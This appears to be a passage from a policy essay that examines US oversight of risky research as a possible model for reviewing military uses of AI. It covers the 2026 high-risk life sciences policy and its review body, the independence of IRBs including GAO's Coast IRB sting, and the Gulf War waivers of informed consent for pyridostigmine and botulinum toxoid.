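The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the lists of agents and uses a definition that can apply to any pathogen. Research is "dangerous gain-of-function research" if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's protection, or recreating an extinct pathogen. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", for instance to public health, farming, the economy or national security. No federal agency may fund research that meets both conditions. Research that could lead to one of the outcomes goes to the new federal review body, the ITPRB.

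Suppose a university virologist applies for NIH funding to study whether a flu virus could become resistant to a new antiviral drug. Resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes. Before applying, she must decide whether her project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. A university official must certify the application. Even if she answers no, the NIH must check her answer when it is considering the project for funding.

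If the virologist thinks her project may meet a definition, she and the university's IRE prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If the NIH is interested in funding the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan might replace the flu strain with a weaker one, restrict who can enter the laboratory, and require the virologist to warn a journal before submitting a paper. The NIH sends these documents to the ITPRB, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable.

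Like an IRB, an IRE has at least five members, but the two have little else in common. All five must know enough biology to review the work. The policy encourages institutions to include people from the local community, but it does not require this or a member from outside the institution. Members may not have conflicts of interest with the research they review. The policy does not give the IRE a vote on whether a project may go ahead, or describe what happens if its members think it should not. The IRE writes its assessment together with the researcher, so it is hard to see how it would register a firm objection. After the NIH awards the money, the IRE checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan, and it can modify the plan with the NIH's approval.

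If the virologist's results suggest that her work may be dangerous gain-of-function research, she herself must halt it immediately and notify the IRE, the university's designated official and the NIH within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report the problem, she may lose her federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The university can face the same penalties. She therefore has strong reasons to stop, but she also has the most to lose if she decides that her own project is dangerous.

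The ITPRB may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year, in which researchers state that a project does not fall under the policy. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could comply without auditing any. A deliberately false attestation can bring the same loss of funding. The policy also tells agencies to write their contracts and grants so that the government can sue over a breach under the False Claims Act.

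The broad definitions worry many scientists, including some who favour strict rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of this research, thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how agencies apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. Both comments appear in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that stopping research in some categories would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

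### Funding a project against the body's advice

The policy does not settle whether the NIH could fund the antiviral project if the ITPRB recommended against it. A table near the beginning lists potentially dangerous research as "permissible following review and recommendation" by the ITPRB. This most naturally means a favourable recommendation, since it would be odd if a project became permissible because the ITPRB had advised against it. But the section on the ITPRB's duties describes a "final recommendation" that serves "to inform the funding agency's decisions", which sounds like advice. The policy does not require agencies to follow the recommendation or give reasons for departing from it, and it does not provide for an appeal.

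The two readings would probably lead to the same result in many cases. The body's task is to ensure that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, which no agency may fund. A negative recommendation would usually mean that the body thinks the project falls under the ban, so an agency that wanted to proceed would have to argue that the body had misclassified it. The agency could argue this because the definition requires a judgement about whether a project "could result in" serious harm to society, and a footnote allows reviewers to weigh a possible contribution to new medicines against the harm. The policy does not specify whose classification prevails.

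The ITPRB also has a weaker legal basis than an IRB, because it exists under an executive policy that OSTP can update, not under an act of Congress. The funding agencies set up the body, and its members include officials as well as subject experts. Members must have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not exclude employees of the agencies whose projects they review.

Under this wording, the ITPRB's review is advisory unless its charter or the agencies' guidance gives its refusals more force. An agency might still find a refusal awkward to ignore, because the ITPRB must publish a report on its recommendations every year. ASPR describes the report as "public-facing", but it must leave out information that could compromise national security, so the public might never learn that an agency had overruled the ITPRB on a military project.

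### Research "critical to national security"

Now suppose the army, which has stockpiled the same antiviral drug for its soldiers, wants to fund the study. The July 2026 policy has no separate exemption for defence or classified research. It applies to any federal department that funds research with biological agents, and its definitions cover researchers in government laboratories, whether the government or a contractor runs them. On paper, the army's project would go through the same steps as the NIH's, although secret biodefence work raises the further problem of who would know there was a project to review.

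The army could ask for a faster review, however. A department head, or a representative, may request one after consulting the director of OSTP and the president's national security adviser. To qualify, the research must have potential benefits that exceed its potential risks, and it must either respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency or be "critical to national security". The reviewing body must have procedures for completing such a review within 30 days, or sooner if a national security objective is urgent.

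The faster route keeps the review and the full ban, and the body could still recommend against the project. Its weakness is that the department making the request apparently decides for itself whether the benefits exceed the risks, which is much of what the reviewers are supposed to assess. The policy does not define "critical to national security", and the department has to consult the two White House officials but does not clearly need their agreement. Reviewers would then have a month, perhaps less, to examine a project that a cabinet department had already called beneficial and critical.

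The policy also requires the ITPRB to give defence and intelligence agencies, among others, a chance to share information that might inform its assessments. This makes sense because a microbiologist may not know which hostile groups are trying to obtain a pathogen. But if the Pentagon is paying for a project or wants its results, it would be among those briefing the reviewers, who may have little means of checking what it tells them. The dispute over the 2012 security briefing shows how difficult checking can be. Board members who attended the same classified session disagreed about whether it was useful, and Patterson could not discuss its details in her reply.

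The dual-use policy also does not require reviewers to consider whether the US armed forces should use the results. That question may seem unnecessary for pathogens, because an international treaty bans biological weapons and the Pentagon's legitimate interest is in defending against them. No comparable treaty bans military use of reasoning models in general. A reviewer who objected to a targeting system meant for lawful use by the US military would find little support in the policy's definition of harm.

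### Whether the new review body exists yet

The policy gave federal agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the ITPRB. Guidance for research institutions was due within 120 days, by 17 November. Another part of the policy gives departments 180 days to issue their implementation guidance, so some may believe they have until 16 January 2027. Institutions also have until that date to set up their IREs.

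Neither the review body nor the NIH's guidance appears to have been announced by early December 2026. An agency could have set up the body without publicity, but there is no sign that it has begun reviewing projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency has set its own requirements. The suspension under the 2025 order ends only once both the guidance and the review body are in place, so a researcher whose project is on hold has no working body to persuade.

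The guidance could also settle some open questions, including what an agency may do after a negative recommendation. Each department writes guidance to suit its own mission and legal powers, so the Pentagon will help write the rules for reviewing its own research. The Executive Office of the President has the final say on all the plans.

### The board proposed in Congress

The Risky Research Review Act (S.854), a Senate bill, would give reviewers more power. The Congressional Research Service lists it and a House bill, H.R. 1864, both from March 2025, among the proposals for independent review or a ban. GAO describes the bills as creating an independent board to "review and approve" federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. If an agency needs the board's approval before it can award the money, the board would have a binding veto over federal funding that a president could not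 remove simply by issuing a new policy.

Under House text published by the Office of Rep. Morgan Griffith, a majority of the board's members could also add categories of research to those the bill lists. The ITPRB can write its own procedures and review criteria, but the policy fixes the categories of research it reviews. The House text also defines federal funding to include contracts, agreements between agencies and money for the government's own research, as well as ordinary grants. A definition limited to university grants would exclude much of the research a defence department pays for.

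Even this board would control only federal money, so a company that paid for its own pathogen research could continue after a refusal unless another law stopped it. The two bills were still proposals when GAO described them in January 2026. The July 2026 policy has the same gap, and notes that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take further legislation. For now, institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report any such work they do with other funds, while those that receive none are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight.

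### Research done on a computer

The policy's treatment of computer research limits its use as a model for AI. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even if it produces a design for a new biological agent or software for designing one, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". This means research in a country that the US government has listed as a concern, or work abroad by a listed person or institution. If a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent from a computer design, the policy applies as usual.

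A biologist could therefore use a reasoning model to design a more transmissible virus without breaching the ban, but she would need a review before using federal money to make it. This distinction is plausible if the danger is that a virus will escape, but less convincing if the danger is that someone else will obtain the design, which was the NSABB's main worry in 2011. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not call for banning the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. A company that trains a general reasoning model is not doing life sciences research, so it would not have to submit the model, or a military contract for it, to the ITPRB.

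## Independence from the employer and the paying sponsor

An IRB can stop a study, but its members usually work for an organisation that gains if the study goes ahead. A university receives grants for research that its own board reviews, and a commercial board earns fees for reviewing drug companies' trials. This financial pressure is the baseline for judging how boards cope with a defence department, because a board that gives way to a paying sponsor is unlikely to resist pressure from the military.

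### Where the rules leave gaps

A board's independence depends on who appoints its members, who pays them and who can dismiss them. It also depends on whether a sponsor can take a rejected study to another board, and on whether anyone outside sees the decision.

The Common Rule does not specify who appoints a board's members, so the organisation that runs the board normally appoints them. The rule requires one member with no ties to the institution, but GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) points out that this member need not be present for a vote. A university's board could therefore approve a study with only university employees present.

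Most members of university and hospital boards are unpaid volunteers with other jobs at the same institution. Commercial boards have more money and can pay their members. The federal rules on conflicts of interest cover members' own stakes but not the organisation's. Many organisations manage their own conflicts voluntarily, so they can also stop doing so. Ten of the 11 organisations that GAO questioned had procedures for managing such conflicts. Five of the six commercial ones kept people who ran the business off the board, and four of the five institutions excluded people whose job was to bring in research money.

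The rules do not give board members a fixed term or protect them from removal. A university could replace a chair who refused too many studies, and a company could stop using a reviewer who drove away customers. There seem to be no figures on how often either happens.

A sponsor may also respond to a refusal by trying another board, which critics call "IRB shopping". The rules do not generally ban this or require anyone to tell the second board about the first one's decision. A university can limit the practice by making its researchers use its own board. A drug company that tests a product at private clinics has more choice, because it can hire any board willing to review the trial.

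Outsiders see little of what boards decide. A board must send its decision to the investigator and the institution but does not have to publish it. Federal inspectors can read the minutes if they visit. Researchers running a federally funded clinical trial must post a consent form on a public website, which shows what they told their subjects but not what the board thought of the study.

### Members with a stake in the study

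Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues surveyed IRB members at medical schools and teaching hospitals in 2005 and repeated the survey in 2014. In the first survey, 36% of the 574 respondents had at least one financial tie to a company in the previous year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials*. The ties included research funding, consulting, royalties and shares. More than 85% of respondents thought their colleagues' ties did not influence decisions.

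Nearly 500 members answered the second survey. The share with industry ties had not changed significantly, but Medical Xpress' *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015) reports that members were handling those ties better. The table's 2005 voting figure comes from the Harvard Gazette (2009).

| | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Members who received payments for serving on a company's speakers' bureau | 14% | 4% |
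| Members who did not know whether their board had a conflicts policy | 41% | 32% |
| Members with a conflict who disclosed it to the board | 55% | 80% |
| Members with a conflict who always left the room during the discussion | 38% | 68% |
| Members with a conflict who had voted on the study anyway | about a third | 25% |

The fall in voting by members with a conflict was too small to be statistically significant in a survey of this size. Such voting breaks federal rules, and members were reporting their own conduct, so the true figure could be higher.

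Industry ties do not always bias members towards approval. The survey also counted a tie to a sponsor's competitor as a conflict, and a member with such a tie might want the study to fail. In 2014, 8% of members had noticed colleagues presenting studies with a bias towards industry, while 14% had noticed a bias against it.

Members can also feel pressure when they have no money of their own at stake. *Members of the Same Club* (Klitzman, 2011) reports on two-hour interviews with 46 board chairs, administrators and members, recruited from among the 240 institutions with the most NIH funding. Some members wanted to help the investigator, and others were the investigator's competitors. Many conflicts that looked non-financial were "indirect financial" ones, in which a member's colleagues or institution gained. A disclosure form that covers only shares and consulting fees would miss these conflicts,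 and members often judged for themselves whether to step aside. Almost everyone on a university board has such loyalties, but interviews cannot establish how often they change a vote.

### The fake device and Coast IRB

In 2008 GAO began testing whether a company with a bad study could find a board to approve it. Its investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device company whose only premises were a mailbox. The device matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in FDA guidance. The investigators sent their plan to three commercial boards, chosen because their initial paperwork was less burdensome than that of other boards.

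Kutz (2009) reported to Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that one board approved the study by seven votes to none after asking for minor edits, including a consent form readable at a fifth-grade level. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, which the board could have checked in a public database. The board also approved the study without seeing the animal tests that the application mentioned.

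The other two boards asked for so much evidence that the investigators gave up. A member of one later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". An employee of the other called it "junk" and asked GAO whether somebody else had approved it. Neither board had any way to find out, or to stop the company from using another board's approval.

*IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) identifies the board that approved the study as Coast IRB of Colorado Springs. Coast had approved trials for major drug companies, and more than 70 research organisations had named it in their written assurances to the government. In April 2009 Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to halt enrolment in existing ones. It closed soon afterwards.

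GAO tested only three boards, too few to show how common Coast's failings were, and it deliberately chose boards with light paperwork. But a company with something to hide would probably choose in much the same way, and it would need only one approval. The other two boards were willing to turn away a paying customer, which counts in their favour.

GAO also set up a fake board. The investigators, who had no medical expertise, advertised it with the promise "Fast Approval!". A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. The trial had private funding and used no FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could have let it begin without registering with any federal agency. Before the fake device company approached the three real boards, HHS had accepted its assurance, which named the fake board as its reviewer and helped the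 company look legitimate. Three HHS employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information was true. HHS has since added a warning to its website that registration does not show that a board is competent.

### Boards run as businesses

GAO uses the term "independent" for boards that belong to no organisation that conducts or sponsors research. Most of their work is commercial. In 2021 two private-equity-owned companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the experimental drug research that independent boards reviewed. Independent boards made up only 2% of American IRBs, but their share of all experimental drug research in the FDA's data rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by disrupting research at universities and hospitals. The FDA plans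 to require a single board for trials at several sites, which would probably give commercial boards more work because they have the most experience of reviewing for many sites at once.

Sponsors value commercial boards for their speed. Two of these boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18. The sample is tiny, but the gap makes sense because commercial boards often meet at least weekly and have staff to prepare the files. University boards meet less often, and some delay a study by trying to improve its design.

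A fast review can still be careful, and commercial boards have other advantages. A single board applies one standard to every site in a trial, whereas the university boards that Goldman and Katz tested in 1982 disagreed about identical studies. A reviewer at a commercial board is also less likely to know the investigator, and the board's owner does not receive the university's grant. These differences remove much of the pressure that Klitzman's interviewees described.

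But a commercial board can lose a customer. Three of the 11 experts GAO interviewed thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to please a client. Some of the companies also sell sponsors other services, such as advice on designing trials, and their investors may own shares in the firms whose products the boards review. Lemmens and Elliot, in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, consider the conflict of interest fundamental. Their opponent in the debate argues that no data link a board's profit status to the quality of its reviews, and that regulators' actions suggest for-profit boards are at least as good as many academic ones.

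FDA inspections since then give the second claim less support. Between 2010 and 2021, 7% of inspections of independent boards ended in the most serious class of finding, compared with 4% of all inspections. The difference may not mean much, because the FDA inspected few independent boards and the most common serious failings were poor minutes and missing written procedures. The Copernicus board gave Congress a more troubling example. According to BioWorld, Representative Bart Stupak said the board had allowed a study of the antibiotic Ketek to continue without examining reports of fraud. Copernicus later became part of WCG.

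Senator Warren's office (2023) said that private-equity takeovers had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. GAO was more cautious. Most of its experts worried that owners' interest in profit or speed had made boards less attentive to harm, but GAO had no measure of whether research subjects were worse off. Consolidation could even make it harder to shop for a lenient board, since a sponsor rejected by one of the two large companies has few other commercial boards to try.

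University boards face pressure mainly from their employer, and commercial boards mainly from their customers. The evidence does not clearly show which is worse. Both sometimes refuse people who pay, so money does not make review worthless, but neither is secure enough from pressure to go without outside supervision.

### How closely the government watches

The FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), both part of HHS, supervise the boards. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA completed about 133 inspections a year, which covered roughly 13% of the organisations running boards under its authority. OHRP completed about seven a year, or less than 1%. Three or four of its roughly 21 staff worked on compliance. Over the same period, the FDA imposed restrictions on eight boards after inspections and OHRP imposed none.

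Supervision has improved only slightly since GAO criticised it. According to GAO, the FDA had found by December 2025 that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulated but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Doing the same for all boards would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times the current number. OHRP was still working on a better way to choose which boards to inspect, and blamed staff cuts for slow progress.

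Inspectors check whether boards follow the rules, which doesn't show whether they protect people. A board could keep perfect minutes and still give in to its sponsor. HHS held several meetings about how to measure how well boards protect people but adopted no new method.

### A regulator with power over the sponsor

This supervision is thin, but a sponsor still has to deal with a regulator that it neither employs nor pays to approve its study. A drug company may find a lenient board but still needs the FDA's permission to sell the drug, and a university that pressures its board puts its other federal money at risk. The FDA did not need to prove that Coast had been corrupt. Once Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, drug companies had little reason to hire it.

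This protection weakens when the regulator and the sponsor belong to the same organisation. Until 2000, the office that enforced HHS's rules on human-subjects research was inside the NIH, which funded much of that research. HHS then replaced it with OHRP, outside the NIH, to give the office more standing, but OHRP and the NIH both still answer to the health secretary.

A trial in premature babies shows how hard enforcement can be in that position. Between 2004 and 2009, NIH-funded researchers at 22 sites compared a lower and a higher range of blood oxygen, both within medical guidelines. Fewer babies in the lower range developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. In 2013 OHRP found that the consent forms approved by the lead university's board had not described these risks properly. OHRP began action against the university, then put the action on hold while it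 wrote guidance on which risks a form must mention. The guidance was still unfinished in January 2023. The delay may have been a fair response to an unclear rule, but it left the finding without a penalty for almost ten years.

The Pentagon can escape this kind of control more easily than a drug company or the NIH can. It can ask the FDA to relax a rule because troops are about to go to war, and its own officials enforce the Common Rule for the human-subjects research it funds.

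## The Gulf War drug waivers and the redefinition of research

The Pentagon asked the FDA for such a change in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August and the United States began sending more than half a million troops to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield. Iraq had already used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own citizens. The Pentagon had a pill that might help troops survive nerve agents and a vaccine against botulinum toxin, a lethal bacterial poison, but the FDA had not approved either for that purpose. The Pentagon wanted to give both to troops without their consent. An Army review board approved the plan for the vaccine, the FDA wrote a new rule to permit waivers of consent, and two courts let the rule stand.

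### Two unproven protections

The pill was pyridostigmine bromide. Nerve agents permanently block an enzyme that the body uses to switch off nerve signals, so the signals continue and the victim can no longer breathe normally. Pyridostigmine blocks the same enzyme temporarily. Taken before an attack, it protects some of the enzyme from the nerve agent, which gives two injected antidotes a better chance of working. Doctors had prescribed it since 1955 for myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, often at much higher doses. The evidence that it worked against nerve agents came only from animals, because researchers could not ethically expose people to nerve agents to test it.

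The vaccine was botulinum toxoid, which the FDA had not licensed for any use. According to the Department of Defense's *Justification for Waiver of Informed Consent for an Investigational New Drug* (1997), a wartime document later declassified, it had protected laboratory workers for 25 years with only minor reactions. A full first course consisted of three injections over 12 weeks. In an experiment with 30 people, 80% had detectable antitoxin two weeks after the third injection.

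In 1972 Congress added a clause to a defence spending bill that barred the Pentagon from paying for research on "a human being as an experimental subject" without informed consent. If the research was meant to benefit the subject, a legal representative could consent instead. This clause, now 10 USC 980, applied only to research. The federal drug law also required consent from anyone who received an investigational drug (one the FDA had not approved for that use), even as treatment. It made an exception where consent was "not feasible" or contrary to the person's best interests.

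The Pentagon dealt with the first law by classifying its plan as treatment, and with the second by asking the FDA to widen the exception.

### Why the Pentagon called it treatment

*The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter of a study by the research institute RAND, sets out the legal argument in a 1990 memo by Gilliat, an assistant general counsel at the Pentagon. Gilliat argued that the drugs would be given to protect troops, not to learn about the drugs. The plan therefore did not fit a 1983 Pentagon directive's definition of research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge. The FDA already let doctors treat some seriously ill patients, including patients with HIV, with unapproved drugs outside a clinical trial. Gilliat also argued that Congress in 1972 had been trying to stop abuses in medical research and had not been thinking about an army facing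 chemical attack. The examples in the Senate debate had included the Tuskegee syphilis study and brain surgery on prisoners.

The argument has some force, because a doctor who gives a dying patient an unapproved drug is usually trying to help the patient, even if the doctor also takes notes. Richard Merrill, who reviewed a draft of the RAND study, thought the Pentagon's conclusion "entirely reasonable".

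At a Senate hearing in 1994, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that hoping to treat people with an investigational drug does not make it a therapy. *Is Military Research Hazardous to Veterans' Health?* (1994), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, quotes his argument. Caplan considered the Pentagon's use of these products research because it was giving them to large numbers of healthy people in desert conditions where nobody had tried them. The staff added that the Pentagon was confusing its goal with the process.

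The disagreement is about whether an activity counts as research because of its purpose or because of how much is known about its effects. A soldier would take the same unproven drug under either definition, but if purpose decides, the organisation that wants to use the drug has great influence over the answer, because it states the purpose.

### The board that approved the vaccine

On 10 October 1990, the Army surgeon general's main board for research on human subjects met for an hour and a half in Virginia. Its agenda, recorded in the U.S. Army's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Human Subjects Research Review Board* (1990), included six protocols, or research plans. The last was a plan to give botulinum toxoid to people at risk during Desert Shield.

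Lieutenant Colonel George Sisson, a lawyer for the Army's medical research command, briefed the board on the plan. He said the FDA had drafted a regulation that would let it waive consent, but the Justice Department had not yet given its opinion on the draft. Some people had raised the 1972 law as an obstacle. According to the U.S. Army minutes, Sisson answered that "what is proposed is not research; it's treatment." He also told members that the FDA would rely heavily on their opinion about whether waiving consent was reasonable.

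The board approved the plan by eleven votes, with one abstention. Its one condition was that vaccinations could not begin until the FDA had given permission to waive consent. This added no new requirement, since the Pentagon already needed that permission. The board voted without the minutes of an earlier scientific review, which it asked to receive "when available".

The one member who abstained, Helen Miller-Scott, worked at the Army institute that had submitted the plan. The U.S. Army minutes do not give her reason, but she may have seen a conflict of interest. Other members voted despite ties of their own. Sisson, a voting member, had represented the Pentagon in talks with the FDA on 14 September. Lieutenant Colonel Gregory Berezuk, who also voted, had attended an earlier meeting with the FDA, and the eventual waiver request named him as the contact for questions (Department of Defense,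 1997). The acting chairman was executive assistant to the head of the medical research command, which recommended the next day that the Pentagon seek the waivers. None of the voting members listed was plainly from outside the armed forces.

None of this proves that anyone ordered the members to approve. They may have believed the vaccine would save lives and refusing it would leave troops defenceless. But they heard the Pentagon's legal position from one of the people negotiating for the waiver, and the minutes record no opposing view. The FDA was waiting for the board's judgement on consent, and the board made its approval conditional on the FDA's, so each could treat the other as the safeguard.

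Inside the Army, too, the vote was only a recommendation. After the chairman signed the minutes to recommend approval, they went to the deputy surgeon general, a major general, who could approve or disapprove. The vote covered only botulinum toxoid. The Pentagon later told the FDA that a properly constituted IRB had also agreed to the use of pyridostigmine without consent. Pyridostigmine may have been among the four more Desert Shield protocols that members received on 10 October for a meeting the following week.

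### Whether an earlier board refused

The Associated Press' *Soldiers Not Told Vaccine Untested*, which repeats a story from the Cleveland *Plain Dealer*, reported that an Army board had ruled it unethical to give soldiers the vaccine without warning them that its effects were unknown. According to the report, the Pentagon then overrode the board, citing national security.

The surviving record of an earlier meeting supports a weaker version of the newspaper story. Annas (1998), in *Protecting Soldiers from Friendly Fire*, quotes a review committee's account of its meeting on 4 October, dated 1991 but evidently meaning 1990. The committee unanimously approved the vaccine protocol and agreed to drop the requirement for full written consent. It recommended a short oral consent statement instead, noting that a 12-week vaccination course left some time to ask people. If this is the board in the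 newspaper story, it objected to leaving soldiers uninformed but did not refuse the vaccine.

Even the committee's version of consent was limited. The committee expected few soldiers to refuse the vaccine once they understood the danger, but a commander could still order a soldier at high risk to take it or replace that soldier with someone who had been vaccinated. Six days later the main board approved the plan on the basis that the FDA would waive consent. The oral statement does not appear in the minutes of the board's discussion.

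### The FDA writes a rule

Enrique Mendez, the assistant defence secretary for health, formally asked for the change on 30 October. He wrote that the Pentagon believed in informed consent in peacetime, "but military combat is different." He proposed that the FDA commissioner decide each case, so that someone outside the military would review it.

The FDA published its interim rule on 21 December, effective immediately. The rule let the commissioner find that obtaining consent was "not feasible" in a specific military operation involving combat or the immediate threat of it. The Pentagon had to request a waiver for each product and show that an IRB had approved its use without consent. The commissioner also had to find that no satisfactory alternative was available and that withholding the product would be against the soldiers' best interests. A waiver would last at most a year.

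The Army board had therefore voted ten weeks before the rule allowing waivers existed. The board had more power than its meeting suggests, because the rule made IRB approval a legal condition for a waiver. A refusal could at least have delayed the Pentagon until it found another board.

Mendez requested waivers for both products on 28 December. FDA reviewers concluded that pyridostigmine was the only potentially useful pretreatment, although they had "less than full certainty" that it worked in people. They also objected to Army manuals implying that human studies had proved it effective, and the Pentagon supplied a corrected information sheet. The RAND history dates both waivers to 8 January 1991, nine days before fighting began, but a Pentagon memo in the Department of Defense's *Requests for Determination* (1997) dates the approval for the vaccine to 31 December.

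FDA officials asked at a meeting with the Pentagon on 30 August what would happen if the FDA refused, and the question remained open. According to the Senate staff report, Pentagon officials said at the time that their own directive allowed the military departments to use unapproved products, though this was not their first choice. The FDA was therefore negotiating with a department that claimed it could go ahead without the FDA's agreement.

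The waiver was later taken as a stronger endorsement of the drugs than the FDA's reviewers had given. General Colin Powell, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the war, told senators in 1997 that the chiefs had approved the drugs with the FDA's "full assurance" that they were safe and effective.

### What happened in the Gulf

More than 250,000 service members used pyridostigmine, according to the RAND history. The Senate staff report cites a Pentagon estimate that about two-thirds of nearly 700,000 troops took it, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, put the number at 400,000. The figures differ because troops gave themselves the tablets and hardly anyone kept records. Doctors in one Army corps reported on 41,650 soldiers who had orders to take the drug. About half had side effects, which most found tolerable, and 483 clinic or aid station visits were related to the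 drug.

About 8,000 people received the botulinum toxoid vaccine. As far as officials could later reconstruct, the regional command made it voluntary because there was too little for everyone, and did not tell the Pentagon until after the fighting. Some units may not have heard about the change. Senate staff interviewed 150 veterans, and 15 of the 17 who reported having had the vaccine said they were told they could not refuse, as did 54 of the 73 who took pyridostigmine. The survey was small and relied on memories several years old, but it suggests that some people who were entitled to refuse were not told so.

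The vaccine probably protected few of those who received it. Most vaccinations did not begin until 23 January, and the war ended on 27 February, before anyone who started that late was due a third injection.

The FDA told the Pentagon that it had not kept its side of the agreement. The FDA's *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (1997) concluded that the promised information about pyridostigmine had not reached all the troops. In a Pentagon survey, 47% of respondents said they had received inadequate information. The Pentagon also had not properly collected reports of side effects. It sent its main survey to 42 Army hospitals, but only 23 replied, and most of those misread a question and counted only their own medical staff.

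The vaccine records were worse. The protocol required a note of every dose in the soldier's permanent record, but the Army left the notes out because it had classified the names of the units that received the vaccine. The doses used and returned did not add up to the number sent. Vaccination was supposed to be voluntary for some troops, but the Pentagon could not produce signed consent forms from them.

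The FDA plausibly attributed these failures to the fact that the medical officials who made promises to the agency did not control the commanders who had to keep them. The same problem occurred in Bosnia in 1996, when the Army used an unlicensed vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, this time with a consent requirement. Briefing papers called the vaccine "very safe", and 141 of the 588 permanent medical records that GAO checked did not mention it. A review board that attached conditions to a military use would face the same problem, because the officials it bargained with might not command the people in the field.

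A presidential committee on Gulf War illnesses found in 1996 that the two agencies had deliberated carefully before making the rule. But it recommended that the FDA reconsider several parts of the arrangement, including whether a board outside the Pentagon should review waiver requests.

### *Doe v. Sullivan*

A soldier and his wife, using the pseudonyms John and Mary Doe, sued the health and defence secretaries to stop the use of unapproved drugs without consent. Their lawyers, from Public Citizen, argued that the FDA's rule went beyond the drug law, that the Pentagon was about to break the ban on research without consent, and that compulsory use violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

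Judge Stanley Harris of the federal district court in Washington dismissed the case on 31 January 1991, two weeks into the war. He held that the choice to use the drugs was a military decision, which courts should not review. He added that the Does would have lost anyway. He reasoned that research meant scientific investigation under controlled conditions, and that the main purpose of using the drugs was "military, not scientific", even if information was collected about how well they worked. He also said that the drug law did not require "not feasible" to mean impossible, and that the government's interest in protecting all the troops counterbalanced the individual's interest in refusing.

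The appeals court heard the case on 18 March, after the fighting had ended, and ruled on 16 July. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Judge Patricia Wald, first held that the dispute was still live, because the rule remained in force and another war could raise the same question. Judge Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the case was moot.

Ginsburg also disagreed with Harris about whether a court could hear the challenge. In her view, the Does were asking whether the law allowed the FDA, a civilian agency, to make its rule, which was an ordinary question for a court. But she found that the FDA had the authority to make the rule, and that neither the research ban nor the Fifth Amendment prohibited it.

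The soldiers lost in both courts, for partly different reasons. The appeal decision helps later objectors because it means a court can review a civilian regulator's permission even when the military wants that permission. It helps much less when someone objects to a use that doesn't need a civilian regulator's permission.

### Was the waiver justified?

The Pentagon's best argument was that a soldier who refuses protection and collapses in a gas attack can endanger nearby soldiers and the mission, while a patient at home who refuses a drug usually takes the risk alone. Mendez argued that a commander could not excuse such a soldier from combat, and that sending the soldier in unprotected would be indefensible. No approved alternative existed, and military rules already allowed compulsory medical care in some circumstances.

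George Annas, Leonard Glantz and Michael Grodin replied in a 1997 comment to the FDA, which Annas reprints. They accepted that the military might require treatments to keep soldiers healthy in battle, but not that it could make them subjects of medical research. They wrote that asking for consent might be burdensome but was clearly feasible, because someone had to hand each soldier the product and could explain it then. They objected that the waiver rule gave soldiers less protection than other adults because of their job, whereas federal rules gave prisoners and children extra protection. They also relied on the Nuremberg Code, ten principles for human experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors and made voluntary consent essential.

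Their reply about feasibility is persuasive, and the regional command's decision to make the vaccine voluntary supports it. Their objection to research without consent depends on rejecting the Pentagon's definition of research. If the drugs were treatment, the Nuremberg Code applies less directly, though soldiers still have good reason to want to know what they are taking.

The unit-safety argument also depends on having enough of a product that works. It was weak for the vaccine, because about 99% of the troops never received any. It was stronger for pyridostigmine, but the Senate staff cited animal studies, published in 1992, suggesting that taking the drug beforehand could make the antidotes less effective against sarin, a nerve agent that Iraq had. Those studies appeared too late for the Pentagon to have relied on them, but uncertainty about a drug's effects is still a reason to be slow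 to override a refusal.

### The decision moves to the president

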